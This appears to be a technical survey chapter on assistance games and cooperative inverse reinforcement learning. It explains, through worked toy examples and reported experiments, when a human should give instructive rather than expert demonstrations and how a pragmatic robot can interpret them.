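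### A lesson followed by solo work

The game has a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts without the human. It models a common way of programming robots, where a person guides the robot through a task and later leaves it to do similar tasks alone. In the cases below, the robot only watches during the learning phase. Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse, in *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit this into the general definition of an assistance game by giving each player a do-nothing action that they must choose throughout the other's phase.

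In the deployment phase, the human no longer acts and the robot can't see its reward, so the robot learns nothing more about θ. By Ramachandran and Amir's rule, it should therefore follow the optimal policy for the mean reward. When the reward is linear in θ, as in all the examples here, the robot can act as though θ were equal to its mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a theorem. It makes the human's problem much simpler, because a lesson can change the robot's later behaviour only by changing that mean.

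### Paperclips and staples

In the proof's example, the human makes one batch of office supplies, and then the robot makes one. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The robot initially considers all these values of θ equally likely.

| | Staples only | Some of each | Paperclips only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human's options | 2 staples | 1 staple, 1 paperclip | 2 paperclips |
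| Robot's options | 90 staples | 50 staples, 50 paperclips | 90 paperclips |

The robot makes 100 items if it mixes and only 90 if it specialises. A robot that knew θ would therefore mix unless one item was clearly more valuable than the other. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ) and the mixed batch is worth 50, so mixing is better when θ is above 4/9 and, by symmetry, below 5/9.

The human makes two items whatever they choose, so they have no such reason to mix. An expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. An expert might make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, because all three batches are then worth 1.

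A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5, the mixed batch 50 and 90 paperclips 22.5, so the robot makes staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes paperclips for the same reason. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Specialising would then earn 45, so it makes the mixed batch.

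These conclusions depend on the human policy the robot assumes. Suppose it believed instead that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. After seeing two staples, its mean estimate of θ would then be 1/6 rather than 1/4.

Let the true θ be 0.49, and let the robot expect an expert. The human can work out in advance what each batch will lead to:

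| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert makes two staples. By making one of each instead, the human loses 0.02 reward in the learning phase but gains 4.10 in the deployment phase. So the expert policy is not the human's best response to this robot (the policy that earns the most reward with it), even though the robot's policy is a best response to the expert.

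For a general θ, the three totals are 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. One of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554), whereas the expert would have chosen it only at θ = 0.5.

If the robot learned the human's new policy, it would not need to change its own. If the human made one of each, the robot would infer that θ is in the middle interval, but its mean estimate would still be 0.5. If the human made two staples, the robot would infer that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and would still make staples. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an equilibrium, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the optimal one. When θ is 0.49, a robot that still expects an expert wrongly becomes certain that θ is 0.5, but this belief leads it to the right action.

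Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 with expert demonstrations, about 69.27 with instructive ones, and about 69.28 if the robot knows θ from the start. Instructive demonstrations therefore recover nearly all of the loss caused by the robot's ignorance, but in this example that loss is only 0.4% of the total. The theorem establishes that better lessons than the expert's exist in some games, but not how much better they usually are.

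Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly. They add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software. The theorem gives experienced users a reason to demonstrate this way, but to do so they also need a fairly accurate idea of how the robot learns.

### When teaching pays

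Teaching is worthwhile when the human gives up less reward than the robot's better choice adds. We can see how this depends on the robot's importance by multiplying every amount the robot can make by a number k. This number can also stand for how many times the robot repeats its job after a single lesson.

For θ below 0.5, the expert choice now earns (2 + 90k)(1 − θ) in total, and the lesson earns 1 + 50k. The lesson is better when

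(2 + 90k)(1 − θ) < 1 + 50k, which means θ > (1 + 40k) / (2 + 90k).

The right-hand side is the lower end of the interval in which the human should teach. The interval is symmetric about 0.5.

| k | Lower edge | Share of θ values where teaching pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.483 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0.446 | 10.9% |
| Unlimited | 0.444 | 11.1% |

With k = 0 the robot produces nothing, and the human should simply perform the task. But the robot doesn't have to be very productive for teaching to pay. At θ = 0.49 the lesson costs 0.02 and adds 4.1k, so it is worthwhile as soon as k exceeds about 0.005. (A robot that small would make less than half a staple, so k is better read here as the chance that anyone ever uses the robot.)

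As k grows, the lower edge approaches 4/9, the value of θ at which a robot that knew θ would switch from staples to the mixed batch. When θ is below 4/9, the expert's two staples already lead the robot to the best action, and a different demonstration would only mislead it.

Teaching therefore adds nothing if the robot already knows enough about θ to choose the best product, even if it doesn't know θ exactly. If both players knew from the start that θ was below 0.4, staples would be the robot's best product for every remaining value, and the human would have no reason to make anything else.

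Teaching also adds nothing if expert behaviour already separates the reward functions that the robot needs to tell apart. If the robot could make only 90 staples or 90 paperclips, it would need to know only whether θ is above or below 0.5, which an expert's choice reveals. If instead the human's options had the same proportions as the robot's original options, with 1.8 staples, one of each, or 1.8 paperclips, an expert would switch options at θ = 4/9 and 5/9, exactly where the robot should. The robot could then learn all it needs from the expert's choice. Teaching helps in the original example because the human and the robot face different trade-offs, so the human's best choice reveals too little about the robot's.

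Finally, a lesson can improve the robot's choice by less than the human loses in giving it. At θ = 0.445, just above 4/9, the robot would gain only 0.05 by making the mixed batch, while the human would lose 0.11 by making one of each to teach it to do so. The human should make two staples, knowing that the robot will then choose a slightly worse batch. The human also needs an action that conveys the lesson. If they could make only two staples or two paperclips, no demonstration would lead the robot to make the mixed batch.

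### Composing an instructive demonstration

When each player has three options, one can compare every combination. When the demonstration is a path through a building, there are far too many combinations to compare, and an exact solution would have to track how each step changes the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give an approximate rule for when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the robot runs IRL.

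The rule uses the fact, familiar from Abbeel and Ng, that two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever θ is. A robot that learns by matching features will adopt a policy that collects, on average, the same features as the demonstration. The human should therefore offer a demonstration whose features resemble those of good behaviour in general. Let φ(τ) be the features collected along a path τ, and let φ_θ be the features that behaviour guided by the true θ would collect on average. The human chooses the path that maximises

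θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward for the path. The second term penalizes the path for collecting more or less of each feature than the average. The number η sets the trade-off between performing and teaching. With η = 0, the rule gives an expert demonstration. It makes sense to raise η when the robot will work for longer, just as a higher k justified giving up more reward to teach.

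Suppose a room has two good spots, worth 1 and 0.8 per step. An expert walks to the better one and stays there for 6 steps, collecting features (6, 0) and a reward of 6. Another path spends 3 steps at the better spot and 2 at the other, for features (3, 2) and a reward of 4.6. Robots that start near the second spot would do well to use it, so let the average features be φ_θ = (3.5, 2.5). The squared mismatch is then 12.5 for the expert path and 0.5 for the other. With η = 0.2, the score (reward minus η times the mismatch) is 3.5 for the expert path and 4.5 for the other, so the human should visit both spots. The expert path scores higher only if η is below about 0.12.

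The squared mismatch stands in for regret, which the human ultimately wants to reduce, because computing regret for every possible path would take too long. This substitute is crude because it penalises a mismatch in an unimportant feature as heavily as one in an important feature.

Drieux and colleagues also point out an unstated assumption in the original paper. The rule makes sense only if the robot's algorithm matches feature counts. Maximum entropy IRL does this, but some other algorithms, such as adversarial IRL, do not, so a human teaching a robot that uses one of them would need another rule.

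### Expert and instructive paths on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. During the first half of each game, the human steers a robot across a grid from its centre. The robot then starts from a random square and navigates by itself. Each feature is strongest at one point on the grid and fades with distance. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows how good or bad each feature is. The robot infers this from the human's steering, using maximum entropy IRL.

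In one illustration, a grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays, so the robot learns where the highest reward is but little else. The instructive path visits both areas, and from it the robot infers a reward function much closer to the true one.

For the main comparison, they drew 500 reward parameters at random, with each weight between −1 and 1, and tried both kinds of demonstration on every one. They did this with 3 features and with 10, and set η by cross-validation beforehand. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, where lower numbers are better:

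| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted paths | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between reward vectors | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The middle row compares the paths predicted by the estimated θ with those predicted by the true θ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Instructive demonstrations were better on all three measures. In the analysis of variance, the F statistic was above 962 each time, whereas it would be near 1 if the kind of demonstration made no difference. F can be large just because the simulation ran many games, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with 3 features and by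 73% with 10.

With 10 features, the estimated reward vector came only slightly closer to the true one, but the regret fell by almost three quarters. The robot still had many of the weights wrong, but those errors affected its behavior less.

These regret figures cover only the robot's navigation and leave out the reward the human gave up while demonstrating. They therefore measure how much the robot learned from the lesson, but not whether the lesson was worth the lost reward.

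Drieux and colleagues rebuilt the experiment from its description because no code had been provided. They used a 10-by-10 grid, gave each player 8 steps, and ran 50 games. Instructive demonstrations again generally led to better estimates, but the results varied so much from game to game, especially for regret, that Drieux and colleagues call their findings less conclusive than the published ones. Some of the discrepancy may come from choices that the original paper leaves open, such as how to compute φ_θ. Drieux and colleagues computed it by averaging the features of the optimal paths from every square on the grid.

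In both experiments, the human was a program that knew the robot's algorithm and followed the rule without error, so the results show what a robot could gain from a very well-informed teacher. Other work, beginning with *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016), provides evidence that people also change their demonstrations when they mean to teach.

### How much noise the robot should expect

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied β, which sets how rational the robot assumes the human is, while the human continued to give instructive demonstrations. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of β and rose towards both extremes.

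At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from any demonstration. At a very high β it expects the human to follow the optimal path almost always. Many values of θ share the same optimal path, so the human cannot show which one is true.

For example, suppose the robot has to work out whether the human strongly prefers coffee to tea (1 against 0) or mildly prefers it (0.6 against 0.4). With an unlimited β, the human makes coffee every time in both cases. With β = 2, a person with the strong preference makes coffee 88% of the time, and one with the mild preference 60% of the time, so how often the human makes each drink can convey the strength of the preference. Nine coffees and one tea favour the strong preference by about 10 to 1, while six coffees and four teas favour the mild one by about 13 to 1.

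A human who knows how the robot interprets mistakes can thus make deliberate "mistakes" to inform it. The simulated human in this experiment made no random errors, but the robot still did best when its β led it to expect some. β describes the robot's expectations, so its best value need not match how accurately the human acts. This result depends on the human knowing which β the robot uses and adapting the demonstration to it.

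### Fast learning as the goal

Researchers in machine teaching (also called algorithmic teaching) make fast learning the objective. They look for the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will reach the right answer. Most of this work is about classification, where the examples are labelled items.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended it to learners that use IRL. In their method, the teacher always demonstrates expert behavior and chooses only where each demonstration starts. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short road over rough terrain or a longer road over smooth terrain. A demonstration that starts next to the goal reveals nothing about this trade-off. The most informative start is where the two roads are almost equally good, because the expert's choice there shows how much farther the expert will travel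 to avoid rough terrain.

The method works by elimination. If the expert takes action a where b was available, then a must be at least as good as b. When the reward is linear in features, this gives an inequality

θ·(μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where μₐ and μ_b are the features that the expert would go on to collect after each action. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. The algorithm estimates how much of the space is left by sampling weights at random and counting how many satisfy all the inequalities. It then picks the starting point whose demonstration would discard the most, and repeats.

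Cakmak and Lopes tested this on four navigation tasks with simulated learners. In the two tasks with a single goal, one well-chosen demonstration was enough, while a learner that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly. In the two tasks with two possible goals, the learner with random starting points needed about 8 times as many as the one with well-chosen demonstrations. All the demonstrations in this comparison were optimal, so the difference came entirely from where they started.

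The case against expert performances is weaker when the teacher can choose the situation. In the office-supplies example, the human had to sacrifice some reward because their only task was a poor test of what the robot needed to know. A teacher who can choose may find a situation in which expert behaviour is also informative, and then the teacher gives up only the time the lesson takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Cakmak and Lopes's method as an approximate policy for the human in an assistance game, one that reduces the robot's uncertainty as much as possible at each step.

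Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the idea of shrinking the space of weights. A small remaining volume does not guarantee that the learner will behave well, and random sampling estimates volume poorly when there are many features. The method can also stop far too early. If the expert demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the inequalities run in both directions and confine the weights to a flat surface. This surface has zero volume, so the algorithm measures no remaining uncertainty, even though the surface may contain many very different reward functions.

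Brown and Niekum instead try to convey the full set of reward functions that fit the teacher's policy. Each flat face of this set corresponds to one of the inequalities above. The teacher must find the fewest demonstrations that together supply the inequalities for every face. This is an instance of set cover, a standard computer science problem that can be solved approximately by repeatedly picking the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities until none are missing. A learner that has seen these demonstrations will choose a reward function that makes the teacher's policy optimal, provided it avoids degenerate reward functions, such as one that is zero everywhere.

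Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features, using single state–action pairs as demonstrations. Even with its most thorough sampling, the volume method took almost three hours per grid and selected 8.5 pairs on average, and the learner still chose wrong actions in 19% of states. The set cover method took about a second and selected 17 pairs, and the learner chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states. The volume method selected fewer pairs only because it stopped before it had taught the task. They also found that a learner that expects well-chosen demonstrations can learn more efficiently from them.

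Machine teaching and assistance games can recommend different lessons because they minimize different quantities and have different targets. Brown and Niekum minimize the number of demonstrations (though they note that other measures would fit), while the human in an assistance game minimizes the reward both players lose. At θ = 0.445, a machine teacher aiming for a robot with no regret would choose the lesson that loses 0.11 in reward and gains 0.05.

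Machine teaching also aims to convey the teacher's own policy in the teacher's own environment. In the office-supplies example with θ = 0.49, two staples are enough to teach the human's policy, because every θ below 0.5 leads to the same choice. But the robot needs to know whether θ is above 4/9, which is irrelevant to the human's own task. Demonstrations that fully teach the human's policy can therefore still leave the robot making the wrong product.

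### When the teacher cannot see what the learner has learned

All of these methods require the teacher to know a lot about the learner. In the office-supplies example, the human must know that making one of each will lead the robot to make a mix. A person who teaches a real robot cannot see what it believes and usually doesn't know its learning algorithm. A computer that teaches a person, for instance to fly an aeroplane, has the same difficulty.

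Misjudging the learner can make teaching much slower. Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018) studied a teacher who conveys a single number to a learner that estimates it from examples. If the teacher had the right model of the learner, one example was enough. If the model was wrong and the teacher got no feedback, the learner kept getting closer to the number but never reached it. Letting the teacher ask for the learner's current estimate made learning considerably faster, even when the answers were noisy.

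When someone teaches by demonstration, the natural way to get feedback is to let the learner try the task. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who does not know how the learner updates its reward function but can periodically watch the learner perform the task many times from every starting state. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2024) consider this too demanding for practical use, so in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* the teacher sees only one attempt per round.

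In each round, their teacher picks a starting state and watches the learner's attempt from there. The learner uses IRL on the teacher, and the teacher also uses IRL on the learner, to infer which reward function the learner currently seems to pursue. The teacher then gives an optimal demonstration that the learner would have been unlikely to produce, to address something the learner still gets wrong.

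Zayanov and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation with 40 short roads, some with pedestrians, stones or other cars. They averaged over 16 runs and counted the rounds each teacher needed to bring the learner's loss, which equals its regret, below a given level.

| Teacher | Loss below 2 | Loss below 1 | Loss below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees the learner's policy exactly | 5 | 11 | 27 |
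| Infers it, choosing where the learner starts | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Infers it from random starts | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Infers it as if the learner never changed | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Gives random optimal demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |

A single attempt per round was enough to halve the number of rounds needed compared with random demonstrations. A teacher who could see the policy needed far fewer still. Choosing where the learner starts helped most early on, but by the strictest standard it saved only three rounds out of 49.

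The teacher in the fourth row used standard algorithms, which assume that one fixed policy produced all the learner's attempts so far. But the learner changes after every demonstration, so its old attempts reflect mistakes it may no longer make. This teacher did well for the first six rounds, then fell behind and needed more rounds than the teacher that did not try to understand the learner.

Brown and Niekum's method also loses its advantage in the driving simulation. Earlier research had found it no better than random demonstrations there, so Zayanov and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The method selects a set of demonstrations without specifying their order, which suits a learner that considers the whole set at once. The learner in the simulation adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration and then moves on to the next, so the most informative set for one learner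 may not be especially informative for another.

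## A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

In the office-supplies example, the robot made the right batch even though it did not expect to be taught. In other games, a robot learns more from the same action if it expects to be taught, because it can then consider what a teacher would have done if θ had been different.

### From "some" to "not all"

People reason this way in ordinary conversation. If Alice says she ate some of the pizza, Bob concludes that she did not eat all of it. Her sentence would be true even if she had eaten the whole pizza, but a helpful speaker who had done that would have said "all". *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* describes this inference and notes that it also requires the speaker to know the facts. If Alice did not know how much was left, her saying "some" would show only that she was not sure she had eaten it all. In *Knowledge and implicature*, Goodman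 and Stuhlmüller model a listener whose conclusion depends on what the speaker knows. In an assistance game, the human knows θ by definition, so this requirement is always met.

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe the general model. It starts from an imaginary literal listener, who assumes only that the utterance u is true and rules out every state of the world w in which it would be false. The speaker chooses words with this listener in mind, and the pragmatic listener interprets the words as coming from such a speaker:

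S(u | w) ∝ Lit(w | u)^β

L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w)·P(w)

Here Lit is the literal listener's belief, P is the prior, and β is the speaker's rationality parameter. The first line is the noisily rational choice formula, with the logarithm of Lit as the value.

Suppose Alice can say only "some" or "all", and Bob thinks she is equally likely to have eaten all of the pizza or only part of it. A literal listener who hears "some" stays at 50%, and one who hears "all" becomes certain that she ate everything. With β = 1, an Alice who ate everything therefore says "all" two-thirds of the time, while an Alice who ate only part always says "some". When Bob hears "some", his belief that she ate only part rises to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75%. With β = 4 it would rise to 94%.

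Goodman and Frank report experiments in which people divided $100 in bets among the objects a speaker might mean, and the model's predictions were close to the average bets. But in several experiments, people did no better than chance when decoding a message required further levels of reasoning, although about 15% of participants in a later study showed some sign of using them.

*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) casts doubt even on whether listeners reason pragmatically. In its experiments, speakers did choose informative words, but a literal reading combined with the prior predicted the listeners' answers at least as well as the pragmatic model did. This matters less for robots, because in an assistance game the human is the speaker and the robot is the listener, which the designer can program to reason pragmatically.

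### Four levels of reasoning

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, define the same steps for demonstrations. If all values of θ are equally likely at the start, the levels are:

1. The literal human only performs the task, and gives demonstration d with probability P₀(d | θ) ∝ exp(β·R(d; θ)).
2. The literal robot assumes that the human is literal, so its belief is b₀(θ | d) ∝ P₀(d | θ).
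3. The pedagogic human picks demonstrations that inform the literal robot: P₁(d | θ) ∝ b₀(θ | d).
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that the human is pedagogic: b₁(θ | d) ∝ P₁(d | θ).

(Milli and Dragan call the robot at the last level "pedagogic", but most papers call it pragmatic.)

In their example, a robot must learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, the two routes are equally good, and a literal human takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, the literal human always takes the pavement. A literal robot that sees the human on the pavement therefore lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3.

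A pedagogic human who may walk on the grass knows that doing so would make the literal robot certain that it is allowed, while taking the pavement would leave the robot's belief at 1/3. By the third formula, this human takes the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75% and the pavement with probability 25%. A pragmatic robot expects this, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it lowers its belief that they may walk on the grass to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20%, compared with the literal robot's 1/3.

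Another round of the same reasoning lowers the belief to 1/7, the next to 1/9, and so on towards zero. In the limit, the human always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so choosing the pavement means the grass is off limits. More reasoning changes nothing, so the pair has reached a fixed point.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, defined teaching as such a fixed point and tested it with a game about rectangles. The teacher sees a rectangle and marks points as inside or outside it, and the learner has to guess the rectangle from those points. If the learner expects helpful points, two inside points in opposite corners are enough to identify the rectangle. When 18 students played the teacher, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners, after adjusting for area. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points also drew rectangles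 with the points in the corners, unlike students who had chosen the points themselves without seeing the rectangle. None of the students had a real partner, and the task was only to convey a concept, with no reward to trade off against teaching it.

### Putting the fixed point into the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner can compute an optimal pair of policies, which avoids endless reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. But this works only if both players are rational and can agree on a plan beforehand. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces these assumptions with a noisily rational human and a fixed point like that of Shafto and colleagues. The human in this model, unlike the teacher in the rectangle game, informs the robot only as far as doing so raises the shared reward.

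Let b be the robot's belief, and let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect after actions aᴴ and aᴿ. The human sees the robot's action before choosing. Four equations define the solution:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))  (1)

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)·b(θ)  (2)

πᴿ(s, b) = the aᴿ that maximises Σ Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)·πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ)·b(θ), summed over aᴴ and θ  (3)

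Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ·E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ)]  (4)

Equation (1) is the usual noisy choice model, except that the value depends on the robot's belief. This makes the human pedagogic, because an action that improves the belief has a higher Q. Equation (2) applies Bayes' rule to the actions of such a human, which makes the robot pragmatic. In equation (3) the robot chooses the best action given its uncertainty, and equation (4) adds up present and future reward.

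The definitions are circular because Q depends on the next belief b′, which depends on how the human chooses, which depends on Q. The solution method works backwards from the last step, where there is no later robot action to influence. At each earlier step, it searches for a human policy and a robot interpretation that are consistent with each other.

Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one run, the human wants soup, but the robot starts by believing the goal is salad. When the human waits on the second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot fails to infer the goal from the same actions.

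They then computed how often the pair would cook the right meal out of four, starting from a robot with no opinion:

| Human's β | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped little at β = 1. The right meal is worth 1, so even when a choice decides the whole outcome, the human favours the better action by only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Mistakes that frequent make the human's signals hard to detect. No people took part in the experiment. Both players also change at once between the conditions in the table, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

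### Waiting as a message

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a second kitchen that is simple enough to check by hand. A sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and a soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. At each step, the human and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they make the meal the human wants, but the human cannot tell the robot which meal that is.

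The robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. A literal human who wants soup is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich is equally likely to start with meat or bread. If the robot sees the human start with bread, its belief in the sandwich rises from 50% to only (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues describe, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if the human were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Across versions of the kitchen with different numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the pair using IRL failed up to half the time.

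Bread can separate the recipes just as well. Suppose there are two rounds, as in the trial Malik and colleagues ran with people. After the robot's meat, three moves remain: two by the human and one by the robot. Soup needs all three, but a sandwich needs only two, so waiting costs the team nothing. Three conventions then guarantee the right meal:

| Convention | Human wants soup | Human wants a sandwich |
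| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Tomatoes | Wait |
| B | Tomatoes | Bread |
| C | Bread | Wait |

When the robot sees bread, it helps to finish the sandwich under B and fetches tomatoes under C. Waiting is therefore part of only some optimal solutions, and bread can mean either meal.

Malik and colleagues also paired each kind of simulated human with four kinds of robot, using four recipes. Averaged over the robots, a pedagogic human got the right meal 94% of the time if perfectly rational and 91% if noisy, compared with 70% and 41% for a literal human. A rational pedagogic human succeeded every time even with a robot that expected a rational literal human. In this cooking task, then, most of the benefit came from the human's choice of actions.

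Only twelve people took part in their trial, ten of them with technical backgrounds. Each cooked with two virtual robots, which the experimenters described as a "student" that expected to be taught and an "observer" that did not. Across all the tasks, the student robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student robot. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

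### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

A literal robot may be unable to learn the human's goal in time, whatever the human does. In July 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gave an exact account of this failure, using a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a third, and the robot adds the fourth. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each misplaced block scores −1.

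A literal human who wants the wide shape puts the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can start with either position, and so chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial belief that the goal is the wide shape. If the human puts the block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

This is the belief of a literal robot that assumes a perfectly rational human. It is an upper bound, because the belief only falls as the robot assumes the human makes more mistakes.

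| Initial belief in the wide shape | Highest belief after the human's move |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |

The robot builds the wide shape only if its belief in that goal is above 0.5. With b = 0.2, its belief reaches only 0.4/1.2 = 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that the goal is the tall shape and puts the last block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a human who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the human cannot correct it before the task ends.

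The ceiling appears whenever an action is best for more than one goal. If k actions are tied for best for the true goal and m for the only other goal, the robot's belief in the true goal after an action that is best for both can reach at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)), which is below 1 if the robot starts out unsure.

One round of teaching and interpretation removes the ceiling. The pedagogic human predicts how the literal robot will respond to each move, assuming that this robot also chooses noisily. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the robot, the predictions are:

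| Human's block | Robot then chooses the side | Robot then chooses the top | Expected reward if the goal is wide | Expected reward if the goal is tall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | 34% | 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | 88% | 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the wide shape still chooses the side. But a human who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and should choose the top, because the literal robot is then less likely to misplace the last block. The pragmatic robot expects this, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that the goal is the wide shape and puts the last block at the side too. If the human is perfectly rational, that single move raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 1, and it would raise any starting belief above zero to 1 as well.

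Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round gives an optimal pair of policies in a class of games they call action-separable. In these games, the pedagogic human's best actions for each goal must differ from those for every other goal, so that any of them identifies the goal. With these actions, the team must also still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the most that any pair of policies can earn. The block task meets both conditions. The office-supplies game fails the second, because a human with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 in reward to teach.

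The theorem assumes that the players are almost perfectly rational. In the block task with b = 0.2, the formulas give the pragmatic robot a belief of 0.71 in the wide shape if the human's β is 5. If the human's β is 2, that belief is only 0.42, and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The method also depends on the imagined literal robot making occasional mistakes. If it never made any, either move would lead to the same shape and the human would have no reason to prefer one. If the imagined robot's β is 10, a human who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.0025 by choosing the side, so only an extremely precise human would respond to the difference.

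The evidence so far comes from proofs and simulations of this one toy task, with no human participants. A person who wants the tall shape but starts at the side without thinking about the robot would also mislead a pragmatic robot. A later section examines this danger. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action is the best signal for several goals.

### Agreeing on what an action means

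In the block task, only one convention distinguishes the goals without losing reward. The wide shape requires a block at the side, so placing one on top must signal the tall shape. The kitchen task has three such conventions, and the human and robot must use compatible ones.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it, such as speaking English or French. It tests compatibility by pairing each agent with every other and recording what they earn. The same test on the two-round kitchen, with both meals equally likely, gives these success rates:

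| | Robot expects A | Robot expects B | Robot expects C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human follows A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human follows B | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Human follows C | 75% | 50% | 100% |

The 75% figures assume that a robot expecting A guesses at random when it sees bread.

All the failures involve bread. Once the human has prepared tomatoes, a sandwich is impossible, and once the human has waited, there is no time left for soup. A robot can therefore work out what either action means from the recipes alone, whatever convention it expected. Each of the three conventions is optimal if both players have agreed on it, but a human who does not know what the robot expects should follow A.

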